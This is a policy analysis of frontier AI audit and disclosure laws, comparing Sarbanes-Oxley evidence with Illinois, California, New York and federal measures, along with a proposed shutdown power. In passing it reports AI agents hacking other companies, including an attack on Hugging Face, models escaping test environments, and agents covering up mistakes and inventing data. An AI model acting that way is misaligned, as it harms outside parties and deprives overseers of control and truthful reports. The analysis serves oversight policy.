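Section 404(b) requires the independent firm that audits a company's accounts to audit those controls too. Companies with a *public float* (the value of the shares that outside investors hold) below $75 million never had to comply, because regulators kept postponing the requirement until Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. Their accounts are still audited. Because of the exemption, economists can compare similar companies with and without an audit of their controls.

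### What the auditors added

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies just above the $75 million line, which had to comply with section 404 from late 2004, with companies just below it, which could wait. Compliance made reported earnings more conservative, which suggests that managers had less room to inflate them. But it also raised costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. The American companies above the line started management testing and auditor attestation together, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

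The smaller companies provided a cleaner test in 2007, when they had to start publishing managers' assessments of internal controls without an auditor's attestation. Kinney and Shepardson (2011), in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, found that these companies disclosed many more material weaknesses than before, without the jump in audit fees that larger companies had faced. They concluded that managers' reports and ordinary audits of the accounts may together be a cheaper way to get small companies to disclose weaknesses.

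Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, looked for control weaknesses that managers of exempt companies had missed or kept quiet about. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but that the companies lost $719 million in earnings by leaving weak controls unrepaired. They also estimated that the companies' market value would have fallen by $935 million sooner if they had disclosed their weaknesses promptly. The $935 million is mostly a transfer from people who bought the shares to people who sold them, so it shouldn't be added to the lost earnings. All these estimates rest on a model of how many weaknesses exempt companies should have reported.

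Companies near the threshold could also choose which side of it to be on. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found signs that some small companies invested less and paid out more cash to stay exempt. Companies that stay small on purpose may differ in other ways from others near the threshold, which would weaken comparisons there.

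On this evidence, requiring managers to test and report accomplishes a lot by itself, and an auditor finds some of what managers overlook or hide. Cost is a weaker objection to audits of AI developers. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for a developer that had just reached the $500 million threshold, and about 0.007% for one with Anthropic's annualized revenue. The benefit is harder to reproduce in AI, because financial auditors work with detailed accounting rules and frontier AI has no equivalent.

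### Where the AI measures fall

| Measure | Description | Officer certification | Management testing | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Required | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Required from 2027 | No | No | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Required from 2028 | No | No | Required yearly from 2028 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | No | No | No | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one |
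| White House Accord | No | No | Promised | Promised |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require test summaries that cover what the model did, not whether staff followed the release rule, so the summaries are not management testing. Neither law requires an officer to sign anything.

Early versions of the RAISE Act required outside evaluation. Like the audit duty dropped from SB 53, this requirement met fierce opposition, and legislators removed it, according to CSIS.

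Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Most of the Act copies California's definitions and duties. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the law firm Skadden. Large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later.

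The audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. That section requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor in the example would have to check whether the March release followed the rule. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but it leaves out the separate sections on incident reports and whistleblowers. A company might therefore get a clean report in a year when it hid an incident from the state, unless its framework had promised to report it.

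The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of them have real authority;
- the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest;
- the lead auditor's signature.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also get the redacted copy, and if they ask to see more, the developer may still redact what the Act allows. The Attorney General would probably need a subpoena to read a redacted passage.

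A developer that fails to commission an audit can be penalized up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A bad report carries no penalty itself, but violating the framework does, and the report would give the Attorney General an expert's written account of the violation. California does not require such a report.

Illinois's law doesn't require certification or management testing. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, managers document and test their own controls before an auditor arrives. An auditor in Illinois may be the first person to ask a developer for dated records of its safeguard tests. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028, and a company that ran one would find its gaps early. The published audit reports could also give outsiders regular evidence of what every large developer does, which frameworks can't provide.

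California has begun by regulating AI auditors. Governor Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating *independent verification organizations*, which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must also decide when to suspend one, for example over a conflict of interest or a cybersecurity lapse. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and the California State Senate calls the framework voluntary in a press release.

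The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with state AI law. The public will be able to report auditors' misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General. Random Lengths News reported that Newsom has ordered agencies to carry out both laws faster. But SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so for now frontier developers don't have to hire an auditor.

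A developer might still hire a verifier for protection in court. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the identified standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Under an earlier version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a model was certified when it injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would have made it harder for people injured by certified models to win in court.

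The White House Accord on Super Intelligence promises more than California requires, but has no legal force. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to four layers, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

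1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking outside systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that makes its own assessment;
4. an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure that staff fix any problems.

None of the four layers includes telling the public what the internal team or the auditor found. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets companies choose between two different services. An evaluator might test how well a model can hack, while an auditor would check whether the company followed its release rule. The Accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A signatory that never hired an outsider wouldn't violate the Accord, though it might face a claim that it had misled the public, like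 the one California has brought against OpenAI.

### What an auditor would check against

Opponents of mandatory audits argue that there is no agreed standard for frontier AI safety. Most American companies assess their financial controls against a framework called COSO, but AI auditors have no comparable framework. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but such standards mainly cover how an auditor gathers evidence. They don't help an auditor decide whether safeguards should block 95% of attacks or 99.9%.

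An auditor can check a company against its own framework without a common standard, but only if the framework makes specific promises. For example, an auditor can check whether testers attacked the safeguards for two weeks. If the framework promises "appropriate" testing, the auditor has little to check, so a yearly audit gives a developer's lawyers one more reason to prefer vague wording.

Standards can also come after the duty to audit. The regulator that oversees American auditors issued its first standard for section 404(b) in 2004 and, after complaints about the cost, replaced it in 2007 with one that focused on the riskiest areas. SB 813 requires California's agency to convene working groups on standards, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Accord's signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards. If only the companies take part,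 they will set the standards that they are later audited against.

### Who would do the audits

Few people can judge a frontier developer's safety work, and many of those who can already work for such a developer. The EU's Code of Practice requires outside evaluation, but CSIS notes that a company may skip it if it can't find qualified evaluators or if the model is similar to one already considered safe. The first exemption may prolong the shortage of evaluators, since a company that can't find one doesn't have to pay for one, and fewer people then have a reason to enter the field.

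Illinois has no such exception. Its audit firms must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety, so an accounting firm could use its own auditing methods and hire specialists for the rest. California exempts licensed accountants from some of AB 1405's rules if they meet certain conditions, which should also attract them to this work. Demand for audits will also be modest, because only a few companies are large frontier developers.

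That small market also makes specialist auditors more dependent on each client's fees. An auditor with five clients that pay equal fees loses 20% of its income if one leaves, compared with 0.02% for a firm with 5,000 such clients.

### Auditors who need the company's goodwill

Auditors have a reason to be lenient even when AI companies don't pay them, because they need access. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, CalMatters reported.

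METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much an outside investigator may depend on the company it examines. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813. The model they used came from the same family as the ones that took part in the attack. They had also agreed not to examine OpenAI's response. None of this shows that METR softened its findings, which were embarrassing for OpenAI, but a less scrupulous auditor could work under the same terms.

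Illinois law addresses part of the problem. The auditor has a legal right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, so it doesn't have to please the developer to get access. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer may still require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises without taking notes, which could slow the work and make it hard for anyone else to check.

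The developer also chooses its auditor and can switch to another the next year. Sarbanes-Oxley gave the choice to the board's audit committee, banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and made the lead partners rotate off the audit after five years. The Illinois Act has none of these rules. AB 1405 forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a client while they take part in its audit. Earlier drafts also barred them from taking one for 12 months afterward.

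Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a stronger remedy in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and under the usual system these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some readings checked again. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

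The experiment is good evidence that an auditor's independence can change how the audited company behaves, and Newsom's expert panel has since suggested that California consider assigning evaluators itself. AI audits would be harder to police in this way because competent experts may disagree about whether a safeguard test was thorough, whereas someone can check a smoke reading by measuring the chimney again.

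### Whether audits would freeze safety methods

Auditors need records, and familiar methods produce the best ones. A testing team with an established hacking benchmark, for example, can show an auditor three years of scores. If the team wants to switch to a better but untried test, it has to explain why the old scores stopped, and may decide the switch isn't worth the trouble. Audits could therefore strengthen the bias toward legible methods that disclosure already creates.

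Whether certification freezes safety methods would depend on what the auditor checks. If the state wrote a list of approved tests, developers would have little reason to run others until officials updated it, and officials would struggle to keep pace with the research. SB 813 requires California's agency to review its criteria regularly, but yearly revisions would still be slow because a benchmark can become too easy within months.

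Under the Illinois Act, a developer can replace its hacking benchmark at any time if it publishes and justifies any material change to its framework, as in California. The auditor then checks the company against the new version, so a developer can replace a demanding test with an easy one and still pass the next audit.

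## Whether disclosure leads to stronger rules or replaces them

Only a law that set its own minimum for testing could stop a developer from switching to easier tests before an audit. Supporters of disclosure laws expect them to lead to stronger laws, while critics fear that legislators will pass disclosure laws instead of stronger ones.

### Two claims to test

The *stepping-stone claim* is that a disclosure law produces something a later, stronger rule uses. This could be information, such as incident reports that reveal a common fault; an institution, such as a state office whose staff understand frontier models; or political support, for example from companies that have become used to regulation.

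The *substitute claim* is that a disclosure law takes the place of a stronger rule. Legislators may feel less pressure to act further once they have passed a disclosure law, or opponents may accept disclosure if legislators drop the stronger rule, which they dislike more.

A strong law that follows a disclosure law does not prove that disclosure led to it, because an accident could have prompted it. Better evidence would be a committee analysis that cites a developer's filing, or a new duty built on an existing office. Showing that disclosure replaced stronger rules requires identifying a particular rule that legislators gave up and evidence that disclosure was the reason. One law can have both effects, since it might displace a rule in one state and later supply the wording for a rule in another. Disclosure can also do neither, as when the EU cut back its climate reporting before most companies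 had filed anything.

### The case for starting with disclosure

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three academic and policy leaders to advise California on AI guardrails. One of them, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had been a prominent opponent of the bill, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025.

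The group took no position on any bill. It started from the weakness of the evidence about frontier AI and recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce the facts later policy will need. Its approach, which it called "trust but verify", has four main parts:

1. Developers publish information about their safety practices and tests.
2. Outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers check what developers say.
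3. A reporting system collects harms that occur after release.
4. Officials compare those harms with their existing powers and find out where they need new ones.

In their Carnegie report of November 2026, Singer and colleagues applied the stepping-stone theory to SB 53. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench bad policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime and write that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

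A simple calculation shows when this argument for light rules works. Suppose a badly chosen safety standard would cost the public 10 units of harm, and legislators who choose one today have a 50% chance of choosing badly. Acting now has an expected cost of 5. Waiting a year adds 3 units of harm from unregulated models. If disclosure during that year cuts the chance of a bad choice to 10%, waiting costs

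3 + (0.1 × 10) = 4

and legislators should wait. If disclosure cuts the chance only to 40%, waiting costs 7 and they should act. The case for light rules therefore depends on how much the state learns from them. SB 53's incident reports taught the public nothing about the Hugging Face attack, the most important event of the law's first year, which counts against waiting longer under the present rules.

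Some of the people who helped develop the theory now work where it applies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California group and helped write the Carnegie report, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Michael Chen, who also helped write the Carnegie report, has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53's reports. Anthropic therefore has a stake in how people judge the approach, but the state has also gained some of the expertise the theory calls for.

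### The critics' case

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, called SB 53 a good first step in late 2025 but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. ARI named four things the law lacks:

- *verification*, because nobody routinely checks whether companies keep their commitments;
- *standards*, because a company could say it does almost nothing about a risk;
- *updating*, because no agency can change which developers, framework topics or incidents the law covers;
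- *emergency response*, because officials cannot act on an imminent danger.

ARI adds that a company that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market would not have to reduce it unless the company's own framework promised to do so.

ARI mainly objects to copying SB 53 at the federal level. California's legislators pass hundreds of substantive bills a year, and SB 53 requires an agency to annually recommend changes to the law's key definitions, so the state can correct a weak law quickly. Congress can take years to amend a law even when members agree. The same text could therefore lead to stronger rules in California but not at the federal level.

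ARI also quotes the California group's warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent checks are necessary. A California State Assembly analysis says SB 53 seeks to carry out the group's recommendations, yet the enacted law requires no independent check. Singer and colleagues say the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. SB 53 lets the Attorney General investigate and sue, but it does not require any official to test a claim.

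### SB 1047 and what SB 53 left out

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required yearly outside audits, a way to shut models down, and incident reports within 72 hours. The state would have issued regulations subject to a board's approval, according to the bill's digest on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation.

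Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it covered large models whatever their risk, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025). But he signed SB 53, which also selects developers by computing power and revenue, so the difference in what the bills required probably mattered more. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 53 as what was politically acceptable in California after the state rejected substantive mandates.

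Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53, so disclosure did not displace that bill. The claim that disclosure replaces stronger rules better fits the audit requirement that legislators dropped from SB 53. According to the California State Assembly analysis, a legislative committee had approved an earlier version with that requirement by 10 votes to 0. Legislators then removed it and kept disclosure. It is unclear whether Newsom would have signed a bill that included audits.

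Published information did play a part in 2025. According to TIME, the California group cited Anthropic's statement that its Claude 4 models might help people create bioweapons, along with a test on which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of virologists. This is fair evidence that developers' disclosures can inform a law, but Anthropic made its statement voluntarily, before any disclosure law applied to it.

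### How New York lost its standard

New York provides the best evidence for the claim that disclosure replaces stronger rules. ARI had praised the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 as a model that SB 53 failed to match. That version banned unreasonably risky releases and required reasonable safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and safeguards. New York dropped these standards in March 2026, when it largely adopted SB 53's text.

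California's disclosure law, SB 53, gave Governor Hochul replacement text with requirements the largest companies already had to follow, and New York could present the change as harmonization. She might have weakened the bill without SB 53, since Governor Newsom vetoed a safety standard when he had no disclosure law to offer instead. But SB 53 at least made weakening the bill easier.

New York cannot have concluded from California's filings that disclosure was enough, because SB 53 had been in force for less than three months and few developers could have shown how they behaved under it.

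Unlike California, New York also gained an office with a general power to make rules, DIGIT. A future legislature could let DIGIT set safety standards without building an agency first. The office could therefore be a stepping stone to stronger rules, although its present powers mostly concern information.

### Illinois, Utah and Colorado

The Illinois Act mostly copies the California law but is stronger because it requires yearly audits. Governor Pritzker signed it ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, so the attack cannot be the reason the Act requires audits.

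This is the strongest evidence so far for the stepping-stone claim, but it concerns the wording of the law. Copying SB 53 saved drafting work and gave companies familiar rules. Illinois did not take the idea of audits from SB 53, since Illinois and New York were already considering bills with annual third-party audits in June 2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Nothing public shows that Illinois legislators relied on a framework or report that a developer had filed in California.

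Massachusetts may go beyond compliance checks. A state Senate bill would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios story republished by Ya Libnan.

Utah's HB 286, much like SB 53, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A state that offers disclosure as a compromise may therefore still face the opposition it hoped to avoid.

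Colorado legislators, under pressure from lawsuits, replaced a law that imposed substantive duties with a weaker one based on giving people notice. The original 2024 AI Act covered unfair automated decisions, such as in hiring, not catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's xAI and the federal Justice Department sued to stop it, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

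### Federal preemption as a ceiling or a floor

*Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law. If Congress passed a disclosure law and barred states from going further, disclosure would legally replace stronger state rules.

Federal attempts to limit state AI laws have come in several forms:

- On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
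- In November 2025 supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defense bill, and 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress in opposition, according to California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*.
- On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones.
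- In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year bar on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed the freeze.
- In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules.
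- On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations.

The December order directly threatens disclosure laws. It directs officials to identify state laws that make developers disclose or report information in ways that would violate the Constitution, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Newsom Signs Executive Order to Strengthen AI Safeguards, Clashing with Federal Policy* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court.

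Under section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, states could not add "new substantive obligations" for AI developers in three areas: outside audits, reports of incidents, and transparency about risk. Read literally, the word "new" might leave SB 53 in force but prevent California from strengthening it in those areas, even though critics call the law inadequate.

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline that would turn this ceiling into a floor. Stronger state laws would survive, and weaker ones would give way. Suppose Congress required incident reports within 15 days and did not require audits. The two designs would treat later state rules very differently:

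| Later state rule | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports within 48 hours | Barred | Allowed |
| Yearly outside audits | Barred | Allowed |
| Incident reports within 30 days | Barred | Gives way to the 15-day rule |
| Emergency shutdown orders | Arguably outside the three areas | Allowed |

If a weak federal disclosure law set only a minimum standard, it would do little harm to stronger state rules. The difficulty would be deciding which law is stronger. For example, a state might require reports within 48 hours but accept less detail than the federal government does.

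As of early December 2026, Congress has not preempted state frontier AI laws, and Trahan's office has not released the full text of her revision. Democrats will control both houses from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That makes a ceiling less likely, though the President could veto a strong federal law. At a debate on 1 December, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote HB 286, objected to even a temporary bar on state rules, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

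### What developers have asked for

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wants one national standard. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions.

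CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, told the same panel as Fiefia that conflicting state rules can burden small businesses most. This argument is reasonable for AI laws in general but weak against the frontier laws, which share most of their definitions and put their main duties on very large companies.

In a 2025 op-ed opposing the ten-year moratorium, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal transparency standard that could then supersede state laws. Anthropic also supported state disclosure laws. The federal standard would have given residents of every state some protection, but as a national ceiling it would have prevented states from trying stronger rules.

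By September 2026, the leading developers supported rules that went beyond disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed California's two laws on AI auditors. Anthropic backed the Massachusetts evaluation bill, while OpenAI backed a narrower version. OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be strengthened a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that the attack prompted the request, rather than any reassurance OpenAI gained from complying with the law.

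Developers also have reasons to support rules they already plan to meet. Ya Libnan notes that Newsom's position on a "kill switch", a way to shut down a dangerous model, matches what frontier companies were already working toward. Developers' support makes a bill easier to pass, but it may limit how far the bill goes beyond current practice.

### Newsom's September order

Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September 2026, two years after he vetoed SB 1047. It told state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI laws within two months. They had to consider four in particular:

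1. placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers;
2. having verifiers check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file;
3. requiring a kill switch and testing it regularly;
4. widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control.

The order cites as its reasons apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and agents that hacked other companies, sometimes "undetected for months". It adds that company leaders had called for slower development and stricter regulation. It does not cite any framework, transparency report or incident report that a company produced under SB 53.

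Several current and former Anthropic employees had also warned publicly about the dangers of the company's models before the order, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. One former researcher did so on social media, a route that SB 53 does not protect. Two days before the order, OpenAI published six reports of "concerning" behavior by its agents, such as covering up mistakes and inventing data. The laws did not require it to publish them.

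SB 53 shaped the remedies. The second and fourth proposals would amend duties it created, and the first uses its category of large frontier developers. The Office of Emergency Services decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. That decision exposed a weakness in the law and gave Newsom a specific definition to ask agencies to fix. Without SB 53, the attack would still have created pressure for a law, but legislators would first have had to decide whom to regulate and which office to involve.

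### The November recommendations

The agencies responded with a report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", prepared with four outside experts. It recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for large developers, which now write their own. State-licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests, assess models throughout development, and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

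The state could also order a company to shut down a model if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate what happened.

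Most of these ideas are older than SB 53, as a comparison with the bill Newsom vetoed shows:

| Recommendation, November 2026 | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State-set safety standards | Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | None |
| Licensed outside verifiers | Yearly outside audits | Dropped from an earlier version |
| Power to order a shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down | None |
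| Reports of losses of control, even without injury | Reports of incidents that raised the risk of critical harm | Mostly only after injury, death or catastrophe |
| Limits on using AI to develop AI | None | Summaries of internal-use risk |

California could have thought of audits, shutdowns and wider incident reporting without a year of disclosure, but political support for them has grown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) attributes the proposals to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments, and to fears about AI that designs its own successor.

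The limit on AI research is newer and shows how disclosure could lead directly to a rule. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the transcript of a podcast that supports the plan, Wiblin says developers would report every three months what share of their computing power goes to AI systems that do AI research, and the state could cap that share if the risk became unacceptable. Officials could track the share over time and act on it, whereas SB 53's frameworks give them mostly descriptions and no such power.

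A cap on the share of chips used for automated research would need careful drafting, because a company could meet it without reducing that research. A company that used 300,000 of its 1 million chips this way would be at 30%. It could meet a 20% cap by cutting the number used for research to 200,000, or by keeping all 300,000 and expanding its total to 1.5 million.

### The next governor and the 2027 session

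The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra's pledge on incident reporting also covers "real shutdown authority", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. He also welcomed state standards and independent verification, but Wiblin points out that he did not mention the cap on AI research. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation, but that statement does not endorse the shutdown power.

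California legislators return on 7 December, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure could take effect on signing but needs a two-thirds vote, which might force supporters to accept weaker terms. A bill passed in a special session would need only a simple majority but would take effect about three months after the session ended. Companies could challenge a new law as a violation of free speech or due process, or as an attempt to regulate conduct in other states.

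The 2027 debate will test the claim that disclosure leads to stronger rules better than anything so far, because by then the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must begin publishing yearly summaries of incident and whistleblower reports. Legislators could use these summaries to decide which losses of control are worth reporting, or how quickly a company can realistically file. If the bill's sponsors cite only the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's own publications, the disclosure duties will have contributed terms to the law but little of the evidence for it.
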